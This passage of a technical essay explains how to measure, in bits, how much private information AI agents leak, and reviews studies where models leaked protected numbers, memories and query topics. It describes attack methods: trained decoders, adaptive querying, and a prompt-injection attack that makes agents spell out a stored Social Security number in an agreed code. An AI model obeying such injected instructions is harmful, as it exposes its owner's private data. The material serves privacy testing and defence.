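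Gain functions account for how much each fact is worth to an adversary. Suppose the adversary guesses both facts, and a correct diagnosis is worth 0.9 and a correct postcode 0.1. The expected gain before any observation is 0.06. It rises to 0.91 if the agent reveals the diagnosis and to 0.16 if it reveals the postcode, so the leaks are now 3.9 bits and 1.3 bits. Somebody still has to choose these weights, as El Yagoubi and colleagues did when they gave a social security number twice the weight of an email address. But in a gain function, the weights also apply to partial and probabilistic leaks, which a judge's yes-or-no verdict can't capture.

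Another complaint is that bits are hard to interpret, and the reply to this one is less complete. Suppose an agent reveals the month and year of someone's birth, with 50 equally likely years and 30 days in every month. An adversary who needs the exact date improves from a 1 in 18,000 chance of guessing it to 1 in 30. A second adversary gets half credit for the right month and year, perhaps because a nearly correct date of birth is enough to find the person in a database, and its expected gain rises from 0.0009 to 0.52. Both improve by a factor of 600, so the leakage is 9.2 bits in each case, although the second adversary ends up with a much higher expected gain.

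*Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) gives the extreme example of a system that holds 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users and reveals one password, chosen at random, with the user's name. An adversary who wants the entire list sees the chance of guessing it rise from 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 1 in 2⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still hopeless. An adversary who wants to get into anyone's account goes from 1 chance in 1,024 to certainty, yet the leakage is 10 bits in both cases. An adversary who wants one particular user's password gains only about 1 bit, because the system will probably reveal someone else's.

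The paper therefore also defines leakage as a difference, V_g(X|Y) − V_g(X). For the whole list the difference is practically zero, and for any one account it is 0.999. Differences can mislead too. Alvim and colleagues consider a rise from one in a million to 30% far more significant than a rise from 40% to 70%, although the difference is almost the same. The simplest solution is to report the expected gain before and after, so that readers can work out the ratio and the difference themselves.

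Smith had already conceded that a single number is unlikely to describe a range of complex threats. Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, in *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics*, say the same of all privacy measures, and cite a 2018 review that covered more than 80 of them. In their example, an adversary is guessing a password, and the leakage depends on the number of attempts. Anyone reporting leakage in bits needs to state what the adversary is trying to do, just as anyone reporting a leak rate needs to state what the judge counts as a leak.

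### What the adversary already knew

The prior matters as much as the gain function. *SNEAK (2026)*, a test of how language models communicate, has an observing model read a message and assign a probability to each word on a list, one of which is secret. The leakage score is the probability it gives to the secret word. If all the words start out equally likely, a score of 0.5 means no leak on a list of two words, but on a list of 16 it means the message made the secret eight times as probable.

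Min-entropy leakage can be zero even when an observer learns something, as with the agent whose sign-off is true with probability 2/3, where "Kind regards" means that the patient has the diagnosis. If half of the patients have it, reading the sign-off raises the observer's chance of guessing correctly from 1/2 to 2/3, a leakage of 0.42 bits. If only 1% have it, "Kind regards" nearly doubles the probability of the diagnosis, from 1% to 2%, but the leakage is zero because the best guess is still that the patient doesn't have it.

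The leakage is above zero for an insurer looking for the few sick patients. Suppose the insurer values finding a sick patient 99 times as much as correctly identifying a healthy one. Before the sign-off, guessing "sick" and guessing "healthy" have the same expected value, so even weak evidence is useful. The leakage under this gain function is again 0.42 bits.

Unless the secret is a planted random number, testers rarely know the right prior. Capacity avoids the problem by taking the largest leakage over all priors. For min-entropy leakage the worst prior is the uniform one, and the capacity, also called maximal leakage, is

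log₂ Σ_y maxₓ p(y|x).

Adding up the largest probability in each column of the channel table (one column for each observation) and taking the logarithm gives the capacity. The sign-off agent has two columns, each with a largest entry of 2/3, so its capacity is log₂ (4/3) = 0.42 bits. Agent B has 16 columns, one for each greeting, each with a largest entry of 1, which gives 4 bits. Agent A has 2³² columns for the codes, each with a largest entry of 1/8, and one for the refusal, with a largest entry of 7/8, which gives 29 bits. The formula doesn't include the prior p(x), so the prior matters only in determining which secrets are possible.

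Capacity also removes the need to know what the adversary wants. Alvim and colleagues proved that, when leakage is defined as a ratio and gains are never negative, maximal leakage is an upper bound on the leakage under every prior and every gain function. They call this the "Miracle" theorem. Issa and colleagues arrived at the same formula by considering an adversary who wants to guess some fact that depends on the secret, where the designer doesn't know which fact. If the maximal leakage is ℓ bits, seeing the output can multiply the chance of guessing any such fact by at most 2^ℓ. This bound suits agents well because adversaries often want to draw a conclusion rather than recover a string of digits. For example, Fairoze and colleagues found that routine task outputs can reveal facts about what an assistant remembers of its user.

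The bound even covers facts the agent never had. A colleague who sees the calendar blocked every Tuesday at four may guess that the owner sees a therapist, although the agent had no medical data. The 2014 paper by Alvim and colleagues shows that the leakage about the owner's health cannot exceed the capacity of the channel that exposed the calendar, however closely the owner's health and calendar are connected.

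Testers can also bound leakage without knowing any probabilities, because a channel can't leak more than log₂ of the number of different observations it can produce. A support agent that must choose one of four fixed replies leaks at most 2 bits per reply, as long as the adversary can't observe anything else, such as response time. For free text, this limit is too high to be useful. A reply of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 could in principle carry 1,661 bits, enough for dozens of social security numbers. A useful bound for free text therefore needs the actual probabilities, which testers have to estimate from samples.

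Shannon capacity, the largest mutual information over all priors, is not a safe substitute for maximal leakage. For the sign-off agent it is 0.08 bits, about a fifth of the maximal leakage. Issa and colleagues explain that Shannon capacity concerns messages that a receiver can reconstruct reliably, whereas a thief can profit from a guess that is only sometimes right. They also prove that no fixed multiple of mutual information always bounds maximal leakage from above.

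### Average runs and unlucky ones

Agents A and C have the same maximal leakage, 29 bits, but their owners face different risks. Agent C reveals much of every owner's secret, while agent A reveals the whole secret for one owner in eight and nothing for the rest. Maximal leakage can't show this difference because it averages over the observations.

Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, define the leakage of a single observation y as

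ℓ(y) = log₂ maxₓ [p(x|y) / p(x)],

where p(x|y) is the probability of secret x after seeing y. This is the most that the observation can help any adversary, whatever they want to guess. For agent A, it is 32 bits when the code appears and 0 bits when the agent refuses. For agent C, it is always 29 bits. Averaging 2^ℓ over the observations and then taking the logarithm gives back the maximal leakage.

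Summarizing leakage by the worst observation can also be misleading. A keypad that accepts a four-digit PIN reveals all 13.3 bits of it to someone who guesses right, but a random guess has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. Smith objected to a worst-case measure because a password checker scored as badly on it as a program that leaks the whole password. The keypad's min-entropy leakage is 1 bit, because seeing the result of one attempt doubles the chance of guessing the PIN from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

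Saeidian and colleagues keep the whole distribution of leakage and let the designer decide which part to limit. A hospital might set a limit that every output must respect. A weaker rule would allow a small probability δ of exceeding the limit, and a still weaker one would limit only the average. Agent A satisfies a rule of "no leakage in at least 7 runs out of 8", which makes it sound much better than "29 bits" does. Differential privacy is one of the strict rules, because its ε sets a limit for every output.

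Unlike capacity, pointwise leakage depends on the prior, and it is higher when the fact learned is rarer. An output that proves a diagnosis shared by one patient in 1,000 leaks 10 bits, compared with 1 bit if half of the patients have it. The adversary can be wrong even when leakage is high. Taylor and colleagues describe a survey in which half of the participants have a criminal record and the publisher switches each answer with probability 1/6. Anyone who reads "yes" becomes 83% confident that the person has a record, a leakage of 0.74 bits. This is also true when the publisher has switched the answer from "no", and the error may then harm the person more than the truth would have.

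### Handling an output further

Someone who receives an agent's output can translate it, summarize it or train a program to decode it, but none of this can add information about the secret. If Z is computed from the observation Y, without further access to the secret X, then Z leaks no more about X than Y does. This is called the data-processing property. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues write that "post-processing can only destroy information". The property holds for mutual information, for maximal leakage, and for leakage under every prior and gain function.

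Disguising a secret therefore doesn't reduce the leak if the adversary can undo the disguise. An agent that spells an access code backwards evades a text search but still leaks all 32 bits. A decoder can only find information that was already in the output, so if it guesses the secret better than the prior allows, the output leaked. A decoder's failure doesn't rule out a leak, because a better decoder might succeed.

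The condition about further access is easy to overlook when agents work together. A second agent that only edits the first one's email can't increase the leak. If it can also open the owner's mailbox, it may add more secrets from there, and the tester has to treat the two agents as one channel.

The theory also assumes an adversary with unlimited computing power. By these measures, an agent that posts a password encrypted with a public key leaks the whole password, because an adversary could in principle encrypt every possible password until one matched. In practice, a long random password encrypted this way may be safe. The measures therefore overstate leakage from encrypted information, although this is unlikely to apply to agents that leak through their choice of words.

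The converse also holds, and its discoverers call it the "Coriaceous" theorem. If one channel never leaks more than another, under any prior and any gain function, it is equivalent to the other channel followed by further processing. This gives a strict meaning to the claim that one agent is safer than another. Agent B is safer than agent C in this sense, because anyone who knows the first 29 bits can discard all but the first four. Agents A and B can't be ranked, because A leaks more about the whole code and B leaks more about its first four bits.

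Saeidian and colleagues found an exception that affects rules allowing leakage in some runs. Suppose someone tries to protect agent A by replacing half of its refusals with random decoy codes. A code now appears in 9 runs out of 16, and 22% of those codes are the right one. Each of these outputs leaks 29.8 bits, since a 22% chance is still far higher than 1 in 2³². The mutual information has fallen from 4 bits to 3.6, consistent with the data-processing property. But agent A no longer satisfies the rule that at least 7 runs out of 8 leak nothing, because more than half of its runs now leak.

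## Estimating leaked bits from an agent's outputs

The formulas for leakage in bits require the channel table, which nobody can write out for a language model. Testers can only run the model with different secrets and look at the replies. They usually train a decoder to guess the secret from those replies, then convert its success into bits. This gives a lower bound on the leakage, since a better decoder might have found more.

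### From guesses to bits

The simplest way to estimate a channel table is to run the system many times with each secret and count the outputs. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) measured how many runs this takes. For a simulated system with 100 secrets and 10,000 possible outputs, counting needed 35,016 runs to give a precise estimate, while a method that treats similar outputs alike needed 333. Counting doesn't work for free text, because an agent rarely writes the same email twice. Cherubin and colleagues showed that testers can use machine learning instead, because with enough training data, a suitable classifier's error rate approaches the lowest that any adversary could achieve.

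For a language model, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw many secrets at random from a known list and plant each one in its own copy of the context.
2. Send the same requests to every copy and collect the replies.
3. Train a decoder on most of the secrets to predict the secret from the replies.
4. Test the decoder on replies to the remaining secrets.

The decoder assigns each possible secret x a probability q(x|y) given the replies y. Its cross-entropy is the average over the test set of −log₂ q(x|y) for the true secret x. A decoder that always assigns the true secret a probability of 1/2 has a cross-entropy of 1 bit.

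Mutual information is H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average entropy that remains after the observation. The tester knows H(X), having chosen the prior, but not H(X|Y). The cross-entropy provides an upper limit on it, because

cross-entropy = H(X|Y) + Σ_y p(y) Σₓ p(x|y) log₂ [p(x|y) / q(x|y)].

The last term is the penalty for using the wrong probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the decoder's probabilities are exactly right. Therefore

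I(X;Y) ≥ H(X) − cross-entropy.

Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, credit this bound to Barber and Agakov.

The agent's sign-off correctly indicates a diagnosis two times out of three, and half of the patients have the diagnosis. A decoder that assigns each of its guesses a probability of 67% has a cross-entropy of 0.92 bits, so the bound is 0.08 bits, which equals the true leakage. A decoder that makes the same guesses but assigns them 99% has a cross-entropy of 2.2 bits. Its bound of −1.2 bits is correct but useless, because leakage can't be negative.

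The second bound, Fano's inequality, uses only the decoder's error rate e. Suppose that someone who has seen the replies asks for the rest of the secret in two steps. They first ask whether the decoder's guess is right, and the answer contains at most h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits on average. If the guess is wrong, they ask which of the other m − 1 secrets is the true one, which takes at most log₂(m − 1) bits. The remaining entropy can't exceed the total, so for m equally likely secrets

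I(X;Y) ≥ log₂ m − h(e) − e log₂(m − 1).

This gives 0.08 bits for both sign-off decoders because it does not account for their confidence. The success rate also gives a lower bound on min-entropy leakage, log₂(m × success rate), since the best adversary guesses at least as well as the decoder.

### Recovering numbers that models refuse to reveal

Fairoze and colleagues applied this method to eight commercial models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They gave each model a random number of one, two, four or eight digits and told it never to reveal or hint at it. For each length they drew 1,000 numbers and collected ten replies to each of 18 harmless requests, such as a request for 20 random four-digit numbers. They trained small language models on these replies as the main decoders, holding back a tenth of the secret numbers for testing.

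The models refused all 160 direct requests, but that was only 20 requests per model, so the refusals alone are consistent with a leak rate of up to 13.9% for any one model. Despite the refusals, the decoders recovered one-digit secrets perfectly from six of the eight models, and two-digit secrets perfectly from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For eight-digit secrets, the best result was recovering 41% of the individual digits, compared with 10% expected by chance.

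For four-digit secrets, Fairoze and colleagues also tried adaptive requests. The adversary decodes the first digit, asks for random numbers beginning with that digit, decodes the second, and so on. This recovered the whole secret from Opus 82% of the time, compared with 44% for requests fixed in advance. With Gemini, adaptive requests did worse. The 10,000 possible secrets hold 13.3 bits, and the success rates convert as follows:

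| Model and requests | Whole secret recovered | Min-entropy leakage, at least | Mutual information, at least (Fano) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, adaptive | 82% | 13.0 bits | 10.2 bits |
| Opus 4.6, fixed | 44% | 12.1 bits | 4.9 bits |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, fixed | 44% | 12.1 bits | 4.9 bits |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, adaptive | 23% | 11.2 bits | 2.3 bits |

The success rate is more informative here than min-entropy leakage, which hardly distinguishes these results because even a 23% chance is 2,300 times better than a blind guess. Adaptive questioning may not explain the whole gap between 44% and 82%, because the adaptive decoders were also larger and trained on 50,000 secrets, while most of the others trained on fewer than 1,000.

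The two bounds differ for two-digit secrets, which hold 6.64 bits each. The lowest cross-entropy was 2.06 bits for Opus and 0.54 bits for Gemini, so at least 4.6 and 6.1 bits leaked, respectively. The decoders also identified every test secret from both models, and by Fano's inequality an error rate of zero means that all 6.64 bits leaked. However, with about 100 test secrets, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, which lowers the bound to 6.3 bits.

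These figures are compatible. A decoder that gives the right digit a probability of 49% and divides the rest evenly among the other nine always guesses correctly, yet its cross-entropy over two digits is 2.06 bits. The figures may also come from different set-ups, because Fairoze and colleagues report the best case for each measure across all requests, decoders and numbers of replies. A single standard decoder had a cross-entropy of 4.2 bits for Opus, which proves only that at least 2.5 bits leaked.

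The decoders never beat chance on secrets of four or more digits held by GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, even with more training data. But GPT-5.4 nano did leak in a separate test with one-digit secrets and real users' requests. Fairoze and colleagues deleted every digit from its replies, and a decoder that used only features of the replies' length still guessed the secret correctly 26% of the time, against 10% by chance. With Opus, a decoder that used the meaning of the digit-free text reached 61%.

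Fairoze and colleagues state several limits of the attack. The adversary must know the secret's length and which model the agent uses, and must be able to query that model freely to collect training data. The developer's instructions must also single out the secret as something to protect. The decoders learned far more from lists of numbers than from recipes or stories, which revealed nothing detectable about two-digit secrets. The secrets were also random, and real ones have patterns that could help or hinder a decoder.

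### Why a secret number shows up in a list

Fairoze and colleagues trace most of the leakage to what they call suppression, in which a model that must protect a number avoids writing it, even in a list of random numbers where it should sometimes appear. Suppose a model lists random numbers from 00 to 99, allowing repeats but always skipping its secret. After 20 numbers, about 81 other values are also missing, so a reader has learned little. After 200, only about 13 others are missing, so the reader has narrowed the secret to about 14 candidates and gained about 2.8 bits. After 1,000, the secret is almost always the only missing value.

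Several results support this explanation. When the context also held other numbers of the same length, the decoder recovered GPT-5.4's protected two-digit number 49% of the time and the unprotected ones 1.5% of the time (chance is 1%). Across the eight models, those that suppressed the secret more also leaked more (rank correlation 0.95), but this mostly reflects the gap between the leaky models and the resistant ones. Opus suppressed its secret less than GPT-5.4 did and leaked more, so suppression can't be the only factor.

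When the secrecy instruction was a long, formal confidentiality policy, the decoder got 64% of Opus's digits right, compared with 43% for the standard instruction and 5% for "Keep it private". This suggests that a developer who insists more strongly on secrecy can make the secret easier to recover. However, the test used only ten held-out secrets, and the decoder was trained only on replies to the standard instruction. A decoder trained on replies to the short instruction might have done better than 5%. Still, Fairoze and colleagues also found almost no suppression under the casual wordings, so at least part of the difference is probably real.

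Recovery also depends on where the secret is located. When the protected number was one line in a user's memory file, surrounded by other personal details and numbers, recovery fell to chance for GPT-5.4 but stayed at 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### When the tester has the model's weights

Anyone who can download a model can guess a secret from its reply without training a decoder. They put each candidate secret into the prompt, compute how likely the model was to write the observed reply, and pick the candidate that makes the reply most likely. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, did this with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They gave the model a four-digit PIN and had it write lists of ten random even numbers, then discarded every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number that differed from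 it in one digit.

With about 20 of the remaining lists per PIN, they recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly (48%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 61%). This success rate corresponds to at least 12.2 bits of min-entropy leakage and 5.4 bits of mutual information. Scoring all 10,000 PINs on every list would have taken too long, so a faster search picked about 300 candidates for full scoring. It missed the right PIN in four cases, and a full search might have recovered some of those.

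The filter is a good way to rule out copying, but it can distort the estimate. Bhardwaj and colleagues needed the PIN to decide which lists to discard, so the data-processing property doesn't apply, and the absence of near-copies gives some information about the PIN. If the lists were random, this would amount to one or two bits over 20 lists, which is too little to explain the recovery of whole PINs.

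Access to the weights also allows a tester to estimate the leakage directly. If the tester can compute the exact probability of each reply under every possible secret, Bayes' rule gives the adversary's true probabilities, and for m equally likely secrets

I(X;Y) = log₂ m − average entropy of those probabilities.

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) uses this identity for a text generator with a finite set of secrets, where the only error comes from averaging over a limited number of sessions. Bhardwaj and colleagues divided each log-probability by the length of the list, which is fine for ranking candidates but does not give true probabilities, so their scores do not work here.

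Poole and colleagues show how to compute a lower and an upper bound on the leaked bits when there are too many secrets to try them all. The tester draws K secrets, collects a reply for each, and divides the probability of each reply under its own secret by its average probability over the batch. The average logarithm of this ratio is a lower bound if the batch average includes the reply's own secret and an upper bound if it leaves that secret out. The lower bound can't exceed log₂ K, so a batch of 128 secrets can show a leak of at most 7 bits. The upper bound, which no decoder can provide, holds only for the prior and the requests used in the test.

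Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested how much a single list reveals, by trying to tell from it which of four PINs, if any, was in the prompt. Using their scores, they identified the right condition 77% of the time, against 20% by chance. When the model had to list integers from 1 to 10, accuracy fell to exactly 20%, because it wrote nearly the same list every time, leaving little variation that could reveal the PIN.

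Stricter instructions reduced the leak in this case. Accuracy was 79% with the usual order not to reveal the password, 60% when the prompt said that the password must not affect the numbers, and 44% when the prompt warned of a leakage audit. This seems to contradict the result for Opus, but the instructions were different. The policy Fairoze and colleagues used forbids disclosing or encoding the secret, and a model can obey it by avoiding the number. The prompts for Qwen addressed the secret's influence on other output, which is the actual problem. The models and scoring methods also differed, so nobody can yet say which wording is safest in general.

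### Memories, stories and links

Most of what an assistant knows about its owner is non-numeric. Fairoze and colleagues took one invented user from the CIMemories benchmark and had Opus 4.6 write routine texts with random subsets of 15 personal facts in its context. They then trained a classifier to tell whether a given fact had been in the context. The classifier's advantage, the share of present facts it detected minus the share of absent facts it wrongly reported as present, was 0.319. A judge that looked for the facts in the text had an advantage of 0.058.

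In one example, an email about the user's productivity mentioned time off for a court case, and both methods detected that fact. The classifier also detected that the user had read two books on adoption, which was in the context but never mentioned in the email.

If each fact is present half the time, the classifier is right 66% of the time and the judge 53%. The classifier's verdict then carries about 0.07 bits per fact, and the judge's about 0.01. One text therefore revealed little about any one fact, even to the trained classifier. The result comes from a single user profile and concerns whether a fact was in the context, which is easier to learn than the fact itself.

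The stories that Holtzman and West collected leaked more, and the decoder was a language model with no special training. The choice between two stories is one bit of information, and Fano's inequality converts the decoder's accuracy into a lower bound on how much of that bit leaked. DeepSeek V3.2 matched its own stories to their secret words 78% of the time, which implies a leak of at least 0.23 bits. Opus 4.6 matched the same stories 87% of the time, which implies at least 0.43 bits, so the first estimate missed at least 0.20 bits of the leak.

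Holtzman and West also found that the same instruction can help against one adversary and hurt against another. When GPT-5.4 was simply told to keep the word secret, readers of its stories were right 42% of the time, a leak of 0.02 bits. When it was told to avoid every theme connected with the word, they were right only 9% of the time. That is as informative as being right 91% of the time, so the leak grew to 0.57 bits. But the stricter instruction made the word harder to name. Given 20 guesses per story, readers named 2 of 210 words across seven models, compared with 45 of 210 under the ordinary instruction.

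The prompt-injection attack by Fairoze and colleagues deliberately makes the agent spell out a secret in an agreed code. They used it on personal agents that held their owner's nine-digit Social Security number, and recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials with Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither model revealed the number in about 350 direct requests. Opus also wrote the number in plain text in 69 trials, where a text search would have found it. Gemini never did, so a text search would have measured its leak rate as zero.

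Agents can also leak private information through their actions. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied what a hostile website can infer from the links an agent follows while researching a question. Across four agents and three models, they reconstructed the concepts in users' questions with an average F1 score of 0.89. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when the attacker misses concepts or invents them. For user profiles built over several conversations, the score was 0.80. Four existing defenses changed the scores by less than 0.03 because the agents' requests contained no private text to block.

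Liang and colleagues also compared types of action on a task in which the agent's interest was one of four topics, which is a 2-bit secret. When the agent responded, its choice of link revealed the topic 94% of the time, and the timing of its requests revealed it 59% of the time. By Fano's inequality, the choice of link leaked at least 1.6 bits and the timing at least 0.4 bits.

### Why estimates come out too low

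A weak or badly matched decoder is the most common reason for a low estimate. When Fairoze and colleagues applied their GPT-5.4 nano decoder to replies written under other secrecy instructions, its cross-entropy rose to between 10.7 and 11.5 bits, while the secret was only 6.64 bits. The resulting bound, about −4 to −5 bits, is too low to show how much leaked. Cherubin and colleagues note that no decoder is best for every system and recommend trying several.

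A tester can also check the decoder on a leak of known size. *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) re-examined experiments in which a user's device runs part of a language model and a server runs the rest. In one set of experiments, only four of the 24 required decoders had passed a test of whether they detect a known leak and read close to zero on scrambled data. A low reading from any of the other 20 could mean a good defense or a broken decoder. The four that passed found leaks in 13 of the 19 configurations.

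Some secrets, such as a paragraph of medical history, don't come from a list with known probabilities, so the tester doesn't know H(X). Neural estimators of mutual information, which are designed for such cases, train a network to tell true pairs of secret and output from mismatched pairs, and compute an estimate from how well it does. InfoNCE, one of the best known, has the network pick the true partner from K candidates, so its estimate can't exceed log₂ K bits. MINE has no such cap, but Poole and colleagues show that its estimates from finite samples are neither upper nor lower bounds.

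McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, compared these methods on simulated data with 153 bits of mutual information. MINE estimated 50 bits and InfoNCE 7. Subtracting one cross-entropy from another gave 150, although the difference is not guaranteed to be a bound either. Errors also occur when the mutual information is small. *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas* (2025) includes a test on pairs of film reviews, in which MINE estimated 1.83 and InfoNCE 1.64 when the true value was about 2.1, and a third method estimated 1.23 when it was about 0.9. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, found that no type of estimator performs best on all kinds of data, though each does on some.

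McAllester and Stratos also proved a limit on any method that makes no assumptions about the data and must give a valid lower bound 99% of the time. With N samples, its bound will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats, which is 2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits. With 1,000 samples the limit is 27 bits, slightly less than the 29.9 bits in a random nine-digit number.

The reason is similar to the birthday paradox. If 1,000 observed keys are all different, they may have come from an enormous set, but they could also have come from a list of a few million. A key from such a list has only about 22 bits of entropy, so no output could reveal more than that about it. Another reason to plant secrets, then, is that a tester who generates the keys at random knows their entropy, H(X). The tester only has to estimate the cross-entropy, which the theorem does not prevent.

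### Why estimates come out too high

Counting replies overestimates leakage when the text varies a lot. Suppose a tester plants 10,000 different PINs and collects one email for each from an agent that ignores its PIN. Every email will be slightly different, so each one appears with exactly one PIN. The estimate is therefore 13.3 bits, even though the true leakage is zero.

A trained decoder can make the same mistake by memorizing its training data, so it must be tested on replies it has never seen. For short secrets, the same numbers may appear in both the training and test data. In the two-digit test by Fairoze and colleagues, every test number had also appeared in training, paired with different replies. This is legitimate because a real adversary can also collect examples of all 100 numbers. In their standard four-digit test, only five of the 98 distinct test numbers had appeared in training,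 so most of the numbers were new to the decoders. Fairoze and colleagues also retrained each decoder with the secrets shuffled among the replies, and its advantage over chance was at most 0.02.

Reporting the best of many results also inflates an estimate. Suppose a tester tries 100 useless decoders on the same 100 one-digit secrets. They will average about 10% correct, but the luckiest will probably score about 18%. Such luck could account for small effects, but not for an 82% success rate on four-digit secrets. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoided the problem by using 12 PINs to choose their search method and the number of lists, then testing once on 50 others.

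Even a properly run test has a margin of error, and for cross-entropy it can be large. McAllester and Stratos show that if the loss on each test secret is at most F bits, the 95% margin with N test secrets is at most F × √(ln 40 / (2N)). If a decoder never gives any secret a probability below about 1 in 1,000, F is about 10 bits. With 100 test secrets, the margin is then 1.4 bits, so a measured leak of 4.6 bits supports only the claim, at 95% confidence, that the agent leaks at least 3.2 bits. With 10,000 test secrets, the margin falls to 0.14 bits.

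## How leakage adds up over repeated runs, tasks and agents

An assistant that handles someone's mail may run thousands of times a year, so its owner needs to know how much it leaks over the year as well as in one run. The total depends on whether later runs leak the same information again or leak new information, and on whether one person sees all of it.

### Running the same task again

If an agent leaked with the same probability p in every run, independently of its other runs, the chance of at least one leak in k runs would be

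1 − (1 − p)^k.

Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked on 32.5% of the AgentCIScope office tasks in a single run. If every run of every task had an independent 32.5% chance of leaking, the agent would have leaked at least once on 86% of the tasks in five runs. Guo and colleagues ran every task five times and found leaks on 46.0%. Across their 12 agents, the four extra runs raised the share of tasks with at least one leak by only 4 to 19 percentage points.

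| Agent | Leaked in one run | Leaked at least once in five | Five runs, if independent | Tasks clean in the first run that leaked later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% | 86% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 45.0% | 54.1% | 95% | 17% |
| Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 49.4% | 68.7% | 97% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 79.3% | 96.4% | over 99.9% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% | over 99.9% | 67% |

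The formula fails because tasks differ in how likely the agent is to leak on them. Suppose that Opus 5 always leaks on 26% of the tasks, leaks one time in four on another 26%, and never leaks on the remaining 48%. Its leak rate is then 32.5% for one run and 46% for five, which matches the measured rates. Because the 32.5% is an average over these tasks, an agent given the same task every week may leak every time or never, depending on the task.

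Other mixtures fit the same two figures but forecast different leak rates over more runs. In the mixture above, the rate cannot exceed 52%, however often the tasks are repeated. If the leak probabilities instead follow a beta distribution, a smooth curve that here puts most tasks near 0 or 1, the rate would reach about 64% after 100 runs. Five runs are too few to tell which forecast is right.

Repeated runs also reveal differences between agents that a single run hides. GPT-6 Astra and Sonnet 5 were 4 points apart after one run and 15 points apart after five, because Sonnet 5 more often leaked in a later run after a clean first one. A small rise does not always mean that an agent is consistent. Gemini 3.8 Flash rose by only 4 points because it had already leaked on nearly every task in the first run, and it later leaked on two-thirds of the remaining tasks.

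### Different tasks over time

Each different task an owner gives an agent is another chance for a fact to reach the wrong person. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) measured how these chances add up for ten invented users. Each user has about 147 personal facts in an assistant's memory and about 46 tasks, such as negotiating a lease with a landlord. In an average task, the assistant should share 7 of the facts and withhold 84. GPT-5 decided which facts to share and which to withhold, using the same three privacy personas as AgentCIScope, and the benchmark leaves out any fact on which the personas disagreed.

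The model under test attempts each task five times, each time receiving the whole memory and writing a message to the recipient. The leak measure, Violation@n, is the share of facts that the model reveals at least once across n attempts at every task where it should withhold them. A fact revealed in one of 200 such messages counts as much as a fact revealed in all 200. The judge, DeepSeek-R1, counts a fact as revealed only if the message states its full value.

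*CIMemories*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, found that GPT-5 had wrongly revealed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. With five attempts at each task, the figure reached 25.1%. It would have reached 40% if the attempts had been independent, so the leaks were again concentrated on certain facts. Across tasks, however, leakage grew faster than the first task would suggest. Forty tasks that each exposed 0.1% of the facts could expose at most 4% in total, so the later tasks must have exposed more on average. A tester who tried only one task could easily have picked one that leaked little.

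The 25.1% measures the total leakage of the owners' information across all recipients, and no single recipient learned that much. In the published examples, a landlord learned when a tenant's nursing license had been suspended, and an HR department received the case number of a divorce. The owner has reason to object to both messages, but nobody can combine them unless the landlord and the HR department share them.

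The other models Mireshghallah and colleagues tested also date from 2025 or earlier. Their violation rates over five attempts ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen3 32B. GPT-4o also shared only 44% of the facts its tasks required, the lowest share of any model, so its low violation rate came partly from sharing less information.

Newer models score much better, but the benchmark has changed too. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) reports violation rates of 2.6% for GPT-5.5 and 16.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) notes that many labels are missing from the public version of CIMemories, and *PrivacyAlign* used GPT-5.5 to write new ones. GPT-5.5 was therefore scored against labels it had written itself. Some labels are also questionable. One marks a worker's attendance record "since becoming sober" as something a performance review committee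 needs to know, so an assistant gets credit for revealing it.

Training can slow the accumulation. *It Takes Two* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, to imitate two copies of itself, one prompted with reasons to share the permitted facts and the other with reasons to withhold the forbidden ones. After 48 CIMemories tasks, the violation rate was about 26% without this training and under 5% with it. On a separate test of including the permitted information, the model scored 66% before training and 64% after. PrivacyAlign reports a violation rate of 51.0% for a reasoning version of the same model, and some of the difference from 26% may come from the labels.

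An assistant's memory also grows with use. When Mireshghallah and colleagues added more private facts to GPT-5's memory while keeping the number of useful facts constant, its violations rose steadily. Memory can also change what users say. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated a user with 24 personal attributes who talks to a support agent over many sessions, and counted how many attributes could be inferred from the accumulated record. With all four models they tested, more could be inferred when the agent consulted its memory than when it did not, and the gap widened from session to session.

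The cause was a feedback loop in which the agent mentions something it remembers and the user then reveals more about it. Removing the agent's mentions of an attribute reduced later disclosure by about twice as much as the single-turn effect would predict. A test that treats sessions as independent would therefore underestimate this leak. Telling the agent not to state or presuppose personal attributes reduced leakage to about the level without memory and kept most of the improvement in the agent's answers.

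### How bits add up

For leakage in bits, there is an exact rule for adding up observations. The chain rule for mutual information is

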